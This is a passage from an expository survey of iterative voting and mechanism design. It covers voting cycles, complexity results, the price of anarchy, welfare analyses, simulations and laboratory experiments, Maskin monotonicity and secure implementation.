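Other close races never settle. With two *abc* voters, one *bca* voter and one *cba* voter, the last two swap ballots forever, as in the three-voter example, and the totals for *a*, *b* and *c* are always (2, 1, 1). In an election with six voters, the totals cycle through (2, 2, 2), (1, 1, 4) and (0, 0, 6). In another six-voter election, they cycle through (2, 2, 2), (1, 4, 1), (3, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 1), so *b* and *a* take turns in the lead. Three voters exchange ballots between the third and fourth polls, which leaves the totals unchanged.

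Cycles can also be arbitrarily long. For every odd number ℓ from 3 upwards, Weigel and colleagues built an election with three candidates and 3(ℓ + 4) voters in which the poll repeats every ℓ rounds and the ballots repeat every 2ℓ rounds. When ℓ is 5, there are 27 voters. Nine always vote for *c*, and the other 18 form nine pairs, each with one *acb* voter and one *bca* voter. The members of a pair either both vote for *c* or split, voting for *a* and *b* respectively. If an odd number of pairs are split, every pair switches at the next round. If an even number are split, the pairs respond differently, according to how much they value *c*. The number of split pairs goes through 2, 5, 4, 3 and 6 and then returns to 2, but by then two of the pairs have exchanged roles, so the ballots take twice as long to repeat. Candidate *c* is far ahead throughout the cycle, so the winner stays the same.

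Such cycles require a near-tie for second place at the start, which becomes rare as the electorate grows. If voters draw their preferences independently from the same distribution and two candidates are more popular than all the rest, the probability of a near-tie falls exponentially with the number of voters. Weigel and colleagues infer that voters coordinate mostly in response to a clear first poll, while repeated polls in a tight three-way race might cause oscillation. They leave open whether this happens in real elections.

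Real voters would not all respond at the same instant, but cycles may still occur. Kloeckner's *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020), cited by Weigel and colleagues, finds that cycles under simultaneous revision survive small changes to the election and persist when a large fraction of voters, rather than all of them, update. It also constructs cycles under approval voting, so cycles do not require plurality's limit of one name per ballot.

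### Groups and the difficulty of prediction

Voters who move at the same time may be coordinating. Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs (2026), in *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting*, let any group of voters change their ballots together under plurality if every member prefers the new winner and votes for it. The process can then end only at a strong equilibrium, a profile from which no group can make such a change.

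Even if a strong equilibrium exists, the voters may be unable to reach it. In one example, five voters have the rankings *abc*, *abc*, *bac*, *cab* and *cba*, and ties go to the alphabetically last alternative. The Condorcet winner is *a*, and the stable profiles are those in which the first four voters all vote for *a*. The third voter would switch to *a* only to replace *c* as the winner, and the fourth only to replace *b*. Goldberg and colleagues proved that no sequence of group moves from the truthful profile ends with both of them voting for *a*.

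They then proved that two questions about such group moves are NP-complete:

- whether an election can reach a strong equilibrium from the truthful profile within a given number of steps;
- whether an election with weighted voters and fixed ballots has a cycle of a given length.

Weigel and colleagues cite these results to show that detecting convergence or cycles in iterative plurality voting is hard. The results apply to coordinated groups, and the second also depends on weights. When equally weighted voters move one at a time by direct replies, with a fixed tie-breaking order, every sequence ends, so there are no cycles to detect.

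In that simpler setting, the hard part is predicting where the process ends. Meir reports a proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that it is NP-complete to decide whether iterative voting from the truthful profile can reach a particular outcome. Goldberg and colleagues describe a related result by Mousseau and colleagues that deciding whether one alternative wins in every order of moves takes polynomial time, but deciding whether an alternative wins in at least one order is NP-hard.

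## How good the equilibrium winners are

In the three-voter example, voters who start truthfully and make profitable deviations one at a time replace the truthful winner, *a*, with either *b* or *c*. Whether that is an improvement depends on how we measure the quality of a winner, and researchers mostly use three measures.

- Truthful score: the points an alternative gets under the rule in use when everyone votes truthfully.
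- Pairwise comparisons: the ideal winner is the Condorcet winner, if one exists.
- Welfare: the sum of all the voters' utilities for the winner. Rankings do not supply utilities, so researchers assume them, usually by giving every voter the same utility $u_1$ for her favourite, $u_2$ for her second choice, and so on.

| Measure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful plurality score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
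| Pairwise comparisons | loses to b and c | beats a, loses to c | beats a and b |
| Welfare with utilities 1, m and 0 | 1 | 1 + m | 1 + 2m |

The alternatives all have the same plurality score, because each is one voter's favourite. On the other two measures *c* is best and *a* is worst, and for welfare this holds for every *m* between 0 and 1. Both equilibria therefore improve on truthful voting, by an amount that depends on the order of moves.

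The welfare comparison relies on giving all voters the same utilities for their first, second and third choices. Suppose voter 1 cares ten times as much as the others, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 instead of 1, 0.5 and 0. Then the total utility is 10 for *a*, 6.5 for *c* and 1.5 for *b*, although no voter's ranking has changed.

### How far the winner's score can fall

The price of anarchy, a standard measure in game theory, compares the best outcome with the worst equilibrium outcome. For plurality it has no upper limit, since everyone may vote for an alternative that nobody ranks first and whose truthful score is zero. Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad is Selfish Voting?*, therefore count only the equilibria that voters can reach from the truthful profile by a sequence of best responses. Their dynamic price of anarchy for a rule $f$ is

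$$\mathrm{DPoA}(f) = \max_{\mathbf{P}} \ \max_{\mathbf{P}' \in NE(\mathbf{P})} \frac{sc_f(f(\mathbf{P}), \mathbf{P})}{sc_f(f(\mathbf{P}'), \mathbf{P})}.$$

Here $\mathbf{P}$ is the truthful profile, $NE(\mathbf{P})$ is the set of equilibria reachable from it, and $sc_f(x, \mathbf{P})$ is the truthful score of *x*. The numerator is the truthful winner's score and the denominator is the equilibrium winner's, also counted from the truthful ballots. An additive version uses the difference between the two scores instead of their ratio. In the three-voter example the ratio is 1 and the difference is 0.

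| Rule | Worst case over all rankings and orders of moves |
|---|---|
| Plurality | equilibrium winner at most 1 point short |
| Veto, three alternatives | equilibrium winner at most 1 point short |
| Veto, *m* ≥ 4 alternatives | ratio at least of order *m* |
| Borda, four or more alternatives | ratio at least of order *n*, the number of voters |

The plurality bound holds because, when voters start truthfully, each best response moves a vote from a losing alternative to the new winner. The set of alternatives within one vote of winning therefore never grows, and an alternative that starts two votes behind can never win. An alternative that starts one vote behind can win, for example when three voters have the ranking *bca*, two have *abc* and one has *cab*, with alphabetical tie-breaking. Truthful votes elect *b* by 3 to 2 to 1. The *cab* voter then switches to *a*, which wins the tie, and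 nobody can improve on that. The winner's truthful score is 2 instead of 3. One vote hardly matters in large electorates, and Brânzei and colleagues show that the ratio is at most 1 + 2*m*/*n* once there are at least twice as many voters as alternatives.

Veto does equally well with three alternatives, where a best response from the truthful profile always vetoes the current winner. With four or more, an unpopular alternative can win because voters stop vetoing it. The smallest case of the proof's construction has four alternatives and 53 voters. Truthful vetoes elect an alternative with 51 points, which only two voters rank last. Another alternative, *c*, has 16 points because 37 voters rank it last. It is so far behind that 26 of those 37 voters switch their vetoes to whichever stronger alternative is currently winning, and eventually *c* wins. None of the 26 can then stop it alone, because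 *c* still wins on a tie-break if one of them vetoes it again. The ratio of the truthful scores is 51 to 16, or about 3.2. Brânzei and colleagues conjecture that this ratio never grows faster than *m*, but have not proved it.

The Borda construction relies on burying. Two voters rank an alternative *z* first, everyone else ranks it last, and several other alternatives tie for the lead. A voter whose favourite is among the leaders can elect that favourite by moving *z* up to second place on her ballot, which pushes the favourite's rivals down one place each. This is a best response, and it seems harmless because *z* has almost no points. After many voters have done this, *z* is nearly level with the leaders. Its two supporters then put it back on top of their ballots, and it wins in equilibrium. The truthful winner's score grows with the number of voters, but *z*'s truthful score comes from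 only two of them.

These results cover only the sequences that end, and under Borda many do not. They also require an unlucky combination of rankings and moves. Brânzei and colleagues describe measuring quality by a rule's own score as perhaps the most debatable part of their model. Plurality benefits most from this choice, since its score ignores everything below first place.

### Welfare in the worst case

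Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, keep the plurality process but measure welfare with any utilities $u_1, \dots, u_m$ that every voter shares. The good news for plurality then disappears. For more than 2*m* voters, the largest possible loss of total welfare is at least

$$(u_2 - u_m)\left(\frac{n}{m} - 2\right),$$

so it grows in proportion to the electorate. If voters care only about whether their favourite wins, $u_2$ equals $u_m$ and the expression is zero, which fits the earlier bound.

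One of their constructions, with 98 voters and utilities of 2, 1 and 0, looks like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 33 | acb |
| 33 | bac |
| 15 | cab |
| 17 | cba |

Truthful votes give *a* and *b* 33 each and *c* 32, and *a* wins the tie. The supporters of *c* cannot elect it, so one by one they switch to whichever of *a* and *b* they prefer. More of them prefer *b*, so *b* wins. Voters prefer *b* to *a* by 50 to 48, but *a* has a total welfare of 114 and *b* only 83, because *b*'s supporters rank *a* second while *a*'s supporters rank *b* last. The Condorcet criterion does not pick a winner here, since *b* beats *a*, *a* beats *c* and *c* beats *b*.

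More generally, if only two alternatives in a plurality election are within one vote of winning under the truthful profile, every sequence of best responses from that profile elects whichever of the two more voters prefer, as a runoff between them would. If equal numbers of voters prefer each, the tie-breaking order decides the winner.

### Welfare on average

A runoff between two nearly tied alternatives ought to help more often than it hurts. Kavner and Xia prove that it does under impartial culture, where every voter's ranking is drawn independently and all rankings are equally likely. The equilibrium winner then has higher total welfare on average than the truthful winner, even if an adversary chooses the order of moves.

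The argument sorts elections by the number of alternatives in contention.

- If one alternative is clearly ahead, nobody moves and welfare stays the same.
- Two alternatives are nearly tied with a probability of order 1/√*n*. If the voters replace the truthful winner, they do so because the majority prefers the other alternative, and the typical gain is of order √*n*. Multiplied together, these give an average gain that does not shrink as the electorate grows.
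- Near-ties among three or more are rarer still, with a probability of order 1/*n* or less, and their contribution vanishes in large electorates.

The gain is in total welfare, so the gain per voter tends to zero. To check the theorem, Kavner and Xia simulated 10 million elections for each of ten electorate sizes from 100 to 1,000, with four alternatives and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Average welfare rose, and two-way ties accounted for the trend. The change stayed close to zero because in many elections no voter had a reason to change their vote.

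Real preferences are not uniformly random, and the result depends on how they are distributed. Kavner and Xia (2024), in *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, study three alternatives and allow only four of the six rankings. Each voter has the ranking *abc* with probability *p*, *bca* with probability *p*, and *cab* or *cba* with probability ½ − *p* each, where *p* lies between 1/3 and 1/2. So *a* and *b* are close and *c* almost always comes third.

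| Number of voters | *p* below 0.4 | *p* above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | welfare rises | welfare falls |
| Odd | welfare rises | welfare rises |

At exactly 0.4, with an even number of voters, the average change shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Elsewhere it stays roughly constant in size.

In this electorate *b* gives much higher welfare than *a*, because the supporters of *a* rank *b* second while the supporters of *b* rank *a* last. Strategic voting replaces *a* with *b* about as often as it replaces *b* with *a*, so the large gains and losses nearly cancel. Two smaller effects then determine the sign of the net change in welfare, which is why the sign depends on parity.

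1. The supporters of *c* settle the contest, and most of them get the alternative they prefer. This raises welfare, and by more when *c* has more supporters.
2. If the supporters of *c* split exactly in half, the truthful winner stays. With an even number of voters, this can happen only when *a* and *b* are tied, so the split preserves *a*, the worse alternative. With an odd number, it can happen only when *b* is one vote ahead, so it preserves the better one.

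With an odd number of voters, both effects raise welfare. With an even number, one raises it and the other lowers it, and they cancel out when *p* is 0.4, meaning that *c* is the favourite of a fifth of the voters. If one alternative is clearly the most popular, neither effect matters, because the average change in welfare shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows.

### Simulated equilibria

The theorems on average welfare cover voters who begin truthfully and respond one at a time. Simulations can also cover every equilibrium that a refinement allows, whether or not voters would reach it. Thompson and colleagues simulated 1,000 random elections with 10 voters and 5 candidates to do this for truth-biased voters, who lie only when it improves the result for them.

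| Result | Share of games |
|---|---|
| The truthful profile is an equilibrium | 63% |
| Some equilibrium elects the truthful winner | 80% |
| A Condorcet winner exists | 55% |
| Some equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner | 51% |
| Truthful voting elects the Condorcet winner | 49% |
| Every equilibrium elects the Condorcet winner | 36% |

On average across games, 42% of the truth-biased equilibria elected the truthful winner, compared with 22% of all pure equilibria. Choosing one of the five candidates at random would elect the truthful winner 20% of the time, so pure equilibria in general do barely better than chance, while truth-biased equilibria do considerably better. Truth bias also excluded the candidate with the lowest welfare in 93% of the games and the one with the highest in 30%.

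These figures weight all equilibria equally, though actual voters might favour some over others. The rankings were also uniformly random, so near-ties are common and candidates differ little in quality. When Thompson and colleagues varied the electorate from 3 to 20 voters and the field from 3 to 5 candidates, the truthful winner's share of the equilibria never fell below 40%. Under *k*-approval, the share of equilibria that elected a Condorcet winner fell as voters approved more candidates.

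When voters know only how likely each ranking is, some equilibria are two-candidate races in which each voter supports whichever of the two she prefers. Such a race amounts to a pairwise runoff, so it can never elect a Condorcet loser, but it can leave out the Condorcet winner.

Meir and colleagues simulated voters changing their votes instead of listing equilibria. Their voters follow the local-dominance model, in which each voter treats every result within some margin of the current totals as possible. They drew 200 elections from each of 108 preference distributions and ran each election 100 times, usually starting from truthful votes. The distributions included uniform rankings, single-peaked rankings, and the Plackett–Luce model, in which each ranking is a noisy signal of a single correct order.

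The size of the margin mattered most. As in the 100-voter example, voters with a very small or very large margin tend not to change their votes. Strategic voting was most common at intermediate margins, and in almost every distribution the quality of the winner peaked there too. Near this peak, the winner was more often the Condorcet winner, had higher welfare, agreed more often with the Borda and Copeland winners, and ranked closer to the top of the correct order in the Plackett–Luce model. Agreement with the maximin winner did not generally improve, nor did agreement with the Borda winner in distributions where voters tend to copy one another's rankings.

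Starting from random votes tests whether the process narrows down the winner. Near the peak, 75% to 85% of the runs for a given set of rankings ended with the same winner. The model was also tested on 225 sets of real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The results there were less impressive only because one candidate was clearly ahead in most sets and few voters changed their votes. In the few cases where the winner changed, the new one was usually the Condorcet winner. The same happened in one of three sets of German pre-election polls, and in the other two the plurality winner kept the lead.

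Local dominance and best responses improve the winner for much the same reason. Supporters of weak candidates switch to one of the leaders, so their votes help decide between candidates who can win. This does not help a Condorcet winner whom too few voters rank first for it to become a leader.

### Elections in the laboratory

Experiments can assign preferences by paying participants according to who wins, so the researchers know when a vote is insincere. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993) used this method to create the problem that voters 2 and 3 face in the three-voter example. A majority of less than two thirds was split between two similar candidates, while the largest group favoured a third candidate. Everyone knew the preferences. If everyone had voted sincerely, the third candidate, a Condorcet loser, would have won.

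Polls before the election made that candidate win significantly less often. The winner was usually whichever majority candidate was listed first on the poll and the ballot paper, so an arbitrary listing order influenced the outcome, as the order of moves does in iterative voting. Groups that voted repeatedly in identical elections also learned to coordinate from their shared history. With polls, the two majority candidates often took turns at winning. All of this is consistent with Nash equilibrium, but the rankings and the voting rule are not enough to predict which majority candidate will win a given election.

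*An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996), a second experiment by the same team, compared plurality with approval voting and Borda. Condorcet losers still won occasionally under every rule, with or without polls. Two candidates usually dominated under plurality, whereas close three-way races were common under the other two rules. Most votes were consistent with some strategic equilibrium, and by the end of a series most were consistent with a single equilibrium, which differed between groups and between rules.

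Tyszler and Schram (2015), in *Information and strategic voting*, removed the Condorcet loser and studied majority cycles. They divided 288 students in Amsterdam into 24 electorates of 12, and each electorate held 40 plurality elections. Before each election, every participant drew one of the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* at random. Participants earned 10 points if their first choice won, 1 point if their last choice won, and either 3 or 8 points if their second choice won, depending on the treatment. Half of the electorates learned how many voters held each ranking.

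| Value of second choice | Rankings known? | Voted for first choice | For second choice | For last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | 93.6% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | yes | 80.6% | 16.9% | 2.5% |
| 8 | no | 79.8% | 19.2% | 1.0% |
| 8 | yes | 74.0% | 24.5% | 1.5% |

At most one vote in forty was for the voter's last choice, which is a dominated strategy. Other departures from best responses were more common. When participants do not know each other's rankings, it is an equilibrium for everyone to vote sincerely, whatever the second choice is worth. Relative to that equilibrium, about 6% of votes were mistakes when the second choice was worth 3, and about 20% when it was worth 8. Mistakes were more frequent when they lowered the voter's payoff less.

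Tyszler and Schram had predicted this pattern with a quantal response equilibrium, in which voters make errors, but less often when the errors would lower their expected payoff more. Using an error rate estimated from a pilot in São Paulo, the model forecast that 6% and 16% of votes would go to the second choice in the first two rows of the table, close to the observed shares. It forecast 31% in the last two rows, where participants voted more sincerely than the model predicted.

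When participants knew the rankings, the candidate with the most first places won 93% to 96% of the elections, compared with 72% to 88% when the rankings were unknown. That candidate's supporters almost never voted strategically. Supporters of the weakest candidate did so more than half the time, as in the simulations.

Whether that is a good outcome depends on the measure. Suppose five participants rank the options *abc*, four rank them *bca* and three rank them *cab*. Option *a* has the most first places, but there is no Condorcet winner, because *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a* by seven votes to five. If a second choice is worth 3 points, *a* also gives the group the most points, 63 against 58 for *b*. If a second choice is worth 8 points, *b* gives the most, 83 against 78 for *a*.

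According to Kavner and Xia, simulations and experiments with human participants have not settled whether repeated voting raises welfare. The evidence they consider includes *Strategic Voting in the Lab*, a 2020 study by Reshef Meir, Kobi Gal and Maor Tal. They suggest testing their own theorem directly by giving participants preferences with *p* above and below 0.4 and checking whether strategic voting lowers welfare in one case and raises it in the other.

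## Rules whose every equilibrium elects the intended winner

The previous section took voting rules as given and judged the winners of their equilibria. In mechanism design, a designer first decides which alternative should win for each combination of true rankings, then looks for a game whose equilibria elect it. The designer doesn't know the voters' rankings, so the game has to elicit that information.

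The literature calls the designer's aim a social choice rule. "Goal" is clearer here, because a voting rule works on ballots whereas the aim depends on true rankings. Let $F(\mathbf{P})$ be the set of winners that the goal accepts when the true rankings are $\mathbf{P}$. A game form $g$ implements the goal in Nash equilibrium if, for every $\mathbf{P}$ that the designer considers possible,

$$\{\, g(s) : s \text{ is a pure Nash equilibrium under } \mathbf{P} \,\} = F(\mathbf{P}).$$

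Full implementation requires that every accepted winner wins in some equilibrium and that no other candidate wins in any equilibrium. Weak implementation requires only that an equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium elects an accepted winner.

### Why asking for the rankings usually fails

In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) imagines an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob know which of two states of the world holds, but the authority does not. It wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second.

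| State | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

Suppose the authority asks Alice and Bob which state holds, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if their answers differ. Alice always answers "state 2" because she prefers gas to oil in both states, and Bob always answers "state 1" because he prefers oil to gas in both. The coin toss therefore decides every time, and the authority gets the right fuel half the time.

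It does better with a game whose strategies have no meaning of their own.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, and Alice then prefers oil to nuclear power, so she plays top. In state 2, bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, and Bob then prefers gas to nuclear power, so he plays right. Each state has one equilibrium, and it gives the intended fuel.

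In voting, the authority's question corresponds to asking voters for their rankings and electing the goal's winner for the rankings submitted. As the section on profitable deviations showed, honest reports are then an equilibrium for all preferences only if honesty is a dominant strategy, which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out for most goals. Even where honesty is dominant, some equilibria can elect the wrong candidate, as when three voters who all prefer *b* vote unanimously for *a*. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, 1979) therefore turns to games in which voters submit something other than rankings.

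### Maskin monotonicity

Some goals are out of reach whatever the ballots are. Suppose a goal accepts *x* under the rankings $\mathbf{P}$. The rankings then change to $\mathbf{P}'$, but every voter still ranks *x* above everything she ranked it above before. A goal is Maskin monotonic if it must then still accept *x*:

$$x \in F(\mathbf{P}) \ \text{ and } \ (x \succ_i y \Rightarrow x \succ'_i y \ \text{ for all } i, y) \quad \text{imply} \quad x \in F(\mathbf{P}').$$

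The alternative *x* may rise, and the others may change places among themselves, as long as none of them overtakes *x*.

Maskin proved that any goal a game can implement in Nash equilibrium is monotonic. The proof uses the winners a voter can obtain when the other voters' ballots are fixed.

1. If a game implements the goal, it has an equilibrium *s* that elects *x* under $\mathbf{P}$. No voter can then obtain a winner she prefers to *x*.
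2. The winners she can obtain depend only on the others' ballots, so they are the same under $\mathbf{P}'$. She ranked all of them, apart from *x* itself, below *x* before the change, and she still does.
3. No voter has gained a profitable deviation, so *s* is also an equilibrium under $\mathbf{P}'$. It still elects *x*, so the goal must accept *x* there too.

Whatever ballots it allows, no game form can implement the goal of electing the plurality winner under voters' true rankings, with ties broken alphabetically. In the three-voter example, the rankings are *acb*, *bca* and *cba*, so the intended winner is *a*. If voter 3's ranking changes from *cba* to *bca*, two voters rank *b* first, and the intended winner becomes *b*. Voter 3 ranks *a* last in both cases, so *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Any equilibrium that elected *a* before the change is therefore still an equilibrium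 afterwards, even though the intended winner is now *b*.

The intended winner depends on whether voter 3 prefers *b* or *c*. Reversing that preference gives her no new reason to leave an equilibrium that elects *a*, because she prefers both *b* and *c* to *a* in either case.

Borda fails the same test. With three voters ranking *abc* and two ranking *bca*, *b* beats *a* by 7 points to 6. If the last two voters switch to *bac*, *a* wins with 8 points, although *b* has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) state in *Implementation Theory* that no game even weakly implements the plurality, Borda or Copeland winner when there are three or more alternatives.

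Goals that depend on the strength of preferences fail for a simpler reason. In the twelve-voter election of the previous section, changing the value of a second choice changed which alternative had the highest welfare but left the rankings the same. A game that picks its winner without chance has the same pure equilibria in both cases, so it cannot elect the alternative with the highest welfare each time.

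### Which goals are monotonic

If a goal always accepts exactly one winner, at least three alternatives can win, and voters may hold any strict rankings, the goal is monotonic only if it is dictatorial. The proof fixes all but one voter's ranking and shows that a monotonic goal of this kind is strategy-proof.

1. Suppose the goal picks *x* for a voter's true ranking and *y* for some false one, and that she truly prefers *y* to *x*.
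2. Consider a third ranking, with *y* first and *x* second.
3. Compared with her true ranking, *x* has not fallen, because only *y* is above it and *y* was above it already. So the goal picks *x*.
4. Compared with the false ranking, *y* has not fallen, because it is now first. So the goal picks *y*, which contradicts step 3.

Therefore no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the rule must be a dictatorship. Using Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies doesn't let the designer implement any more rules here.

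One way to avoid this problem is to accept several winners. For example, a goal could accept each alternative unless some other one is better for everybody. This goal is monotonic, but in the three-voter example it accepts *a*, *b* and *c*, because each is somebody's favourite, so it gives no guidance.

Knowing something about the voters helps more. Suppose the designer knows that preferences are single-peaked on the line *a*, *c*, *b*, as in the example, so the possible rankings are *acb*, *cab*, *cba* and *bca*. With an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner always exists. Electing it is a monotonic goal, because an alternative keeps all its pairwise majorities if no voter lowers it in their ranking.

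### Maskin's mechanism

Monotonicity is necessary but not always sufficient. Maskin's theorem adds a condition called no veto power, which requires the goal to accept any alternative that all voters, or all but one, rank first. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), which Maskin had circulated since 1977, proves that with three or more voters, each goal that satisfies both conditions has a game form that implements it.

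The proof constructs a game in which each of the *n* voters submits a list of the rankings she says the voters hold, the name of an alternative, and an integer from 1 to *n*. The winner depends on how far the submissions agree.

- Agreement: if all voters submit the same rankings and the same alternative, and the goal accepts that alternative for those rankings, it wins.
- Objection: if all but one agree in this way, the objector gets the alternative she names, unless the others' list says that she prefers it to the agreed one. In that case the agreed one wins.
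- Contest: in every other case, the voters' integers are added up and divided by *n*. The remainder is the number of the voter whose named alternative wins, with a remainder of 0 standing for voter *n*.

Under the rule for objections, an objector can get a different alternative only if the others have reported that she would dislike the change. She therefore has no reason to object if their report is true, but she may gain by objecting if it is false.

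Suppose the goal in the three-voter example is to elect the Condorcet winner, *c*. If all three voters submit the true rankings and *c*, none of them can gain by changing her submission. Voter 1 would rather have *a*, but the others have truthfully reported that she prefers *a* to *c*, so her objection fails. Voter 2's objection in favor of *b* fails for the same reason.

Now suppose that all three submit *a* and claim that everyone's ranking is *acb*. Under the median rule, a unanimous vote for *a* was an equilibrium. Here it is not, because voter 3 can object by naming *c*. The others have said that she ranks *c* below *a*, so the rule elects *c*, which she truly prefers.

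Every false agreement on *a* fails in this way. To make *a* the Condorcet winner, the list must assign the ranking *acb* to at least two voters, so at least one of them is voter 2 or voter 3. That voter can obtain *c*. An agreement on *b* must assign *bca* to two voters, so at least one of them is voter 1 or voter 3, both of whom prefer *c*. In general, if the agreed winner is not acceptable under the goal for the true rankings, monotonicity implies that some voter truly prefers an alternative that the list ranks below that winner for her. She can object and get that alternative.

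The contest removes the remaining unwanted equilibria. If the integers are 1, 3 and 2, they add up to 6, the remainder is 0, and voter 3 chooses the winner. Voter 1 could get the choice by submitting 2 instead, which makes the total 7, and voter 2 could get it by submitting 2, which makes the total 5. Any voter can get the choice in this way, and when there is a single objector, any of the other voters can start a contest. A profile without agreement is therefore an equilibrium only if the winner is the favourite of all the voters or all but one. The no veto power condition then implies that the winner is an accepted one. In the example the three favourites differ, so there are no such equilibria.

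With two alternatives and three voters who have strict rankings, majority rule satisfies both of Maskin's conditions, so every pure equilibrium of his mechanism elects the majority's favourite, whereas an ordinary majority vote has some pure equilibria that elect the other alternative.

No veto power is more demanding than it sounds, and the Borda rule violates it. Suppose two voters rank *bacd* and a third ranks *acdb*. Borda elects *a* by 7 points to 6, although two of the three voters rank *b* first. The condition is also not always necessary. Maskin and Sjostrom report a theorem by Hervé Moulin that monotonicity alone suffices, with three or more voters, for goals that treat all alternatives alike. Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, show that monotonicity suffices for any goal if the game may use lotteries or hand out awards, neither of which occurs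 in equilibrium.

### Two voters

With two voters, the mechanism breaks down because nobody can tell which one is the objector. In *Construction of Outcome Functions Guaranteeing Existence and Pareto Optimality of Nash Equilibria*, Schmeidler and Hurwicz (1978) set a weaker requirement than implementing a particular goal. They looked for non-dictatorial game forms that have at least one equilibrium for every set of rankings and elect only efficient winners in equilibrium. With strict rankings, such game forms exist for three or more voters but not for two.

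Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof for two voters.

1. For each alternative *a*, one of the voters can always obtain *a*, whatever the other does. Otherwise each has a ballot that keeps *a* out of the other's reach. Let both cast those ballots, and call the winner *x*. If both voters rank *a* first and *x* second, this is an equilibrium, and *x* is inefficient.
2. The same voter must have this power over every alternative. Suppose voter 1 can always obtain *a* and voter 2 can always obtain *b*. If voter 1 likes *a* best and voter 2 likes *b* best, one of them always wants to change her ballot, so there is no equilibrium.
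3. That voter is a dictator.

The two-voter game without a sink, described in the section on the deviation graph, fails at step 2.

Requiring every equilibrium winner to be efficient is much weaker than requiring one particular winner. With three voters and strict rankings, the kingmaker rule from the section on successive deviations meets the weaker requirement. Voter 1 names voter 2 or voter 3, whose choice then wins. Profitable deviations always end under this rule, so an equilibrium exists. The named voter gets her favourite in every equilibrium, so the winner is efficient. In the three-voter example, efficiency excludes *a*, but *b* can still win. If voter 1 names voter 2, and voters 2 and 3 both choose *b*, nobody can gain by deviating, although a majority prefers *c* to *b*.

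### Objections to the mechanism

With ten voters and five alternatives, each voter in Maskin's game would have to choose among about 6 × 10²⁰ lists of rankings. Saijo's *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin–Williams Theorem* shows that under the same conditions each voter only needs to report her own ranking and one neighbour's, which leaves 14,400 combinations. Maskin and Sjostrom note that such mechanisms are used to establish which goals are attainable and are not meant to be realistic. They add that a designer with a particular goal would look for something simpler.

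The contest is harder to defend. It removes bad pure equilibria because some voter always wants to change her integer, but voters can also choose their integers at random. Suppose each voter in the example names her favourite, together with a list of rankings for which the goal would reject it, so that no agreement can form. If all three draw integers with equal probabilities, each has a one-third chance of choosing the winner, whatever integer she submits. Nobody can gain by deviating, so this is a mixed equilibrium in which the Condorcet loser wins a third of the time.

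The theorem also assumes that the voters know one another's rankings. Maskin and Sjostrom accept that one can read the results as working out what this assumption implies. Similar theorems exist for voters with private information, but they need an extra condition that gives each voter a reason to reveal what she knows.

Even well-informed voters have to predict one another's submissions. Dasgupta and colleagues noted in 1979 that little was known about designing games in which voters who adjust step by step would reach the equilibrium. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, argues that the weaknesses of Nash equilibrium matter less when somebody has designed the game, because the players know the rules, experimenters can test the same game that people will play, and the designer can sometimes choose a game with a single equilibrium. This is a good answer for simple games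 such as the one with Alice and Bob, but it is less convincing for a game whose bad equilibria disappear only because of a contest that no one can settle.

### Secure implementation

Saijo and colleagues propose a stricter standard that avoids much of this. They call a goal securely implementable if some game gives every voter a dominant strategy, and both these strategies and every Nash equilibrium elect the intended winner. Voters then don't need to predict each other's behaviour. Saijo and colleagues prove that such games also elect the intended winner whatever voters believe about each other's preferences, and when voters randomise.

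They show that two conditions, strategy-proofness and the rectangular property, are necessary and sufficient. In any equilibrium of a strategy-proof rule, any one voter can switch to her honest ballot without changing the winner, as the section on multiple equilibria showed. With strict rankings, the rectangular property requires that the winner also stay the same when all voters switch at once, which rules out bad equilibria. Under these two conditions, the designer can simply ask voters for their preferences, so elaborate ballots are of no use.

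Some decisions that involve money satisfy both conditions. Suppose two people share a heating system, and person *i* values the setting *y* at $-(y - r_i)^2$, where $r_i$ is her ideal. The system uses the average of the two stated ideals, and each person pays the squared distance between the setting and the other's stated ideal. If person 2 states $t_2$, person 1's total is

$$-(y - r_1)^2 - (y - t_2)^2,$$

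which is highest when *y* is halfway between $r_1$ and $t_2$. Only an honest statement gives that setting. With ideals of 2 and 6, the setting is 4 and person 1's total is −8. If she states 0 instead, the setting is 3 and her total is −10. Every misstatement changes the result and costs her something, so honesty is the only equilibrium.

In elections, by contrast, changing one ballot usually does not change the winner. Saijo and colleagues prove that when voters have single-peaked preferences over a continuous range and there are no payments, a securely implementable goal that always accepts exactly one winner is dictatorial. The median rule fails because everyone can name the same wrong position. If the goal may accept several winners, it must sometimes accept inefficient ones. For example, a rule may let every voter veto a change to the status quo. Two voters who both want the change may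 still veto it, and neither can then bring it about alone. The rule counts as secure only because the goal always accepts the status quo, even when everybody would prefer the change.

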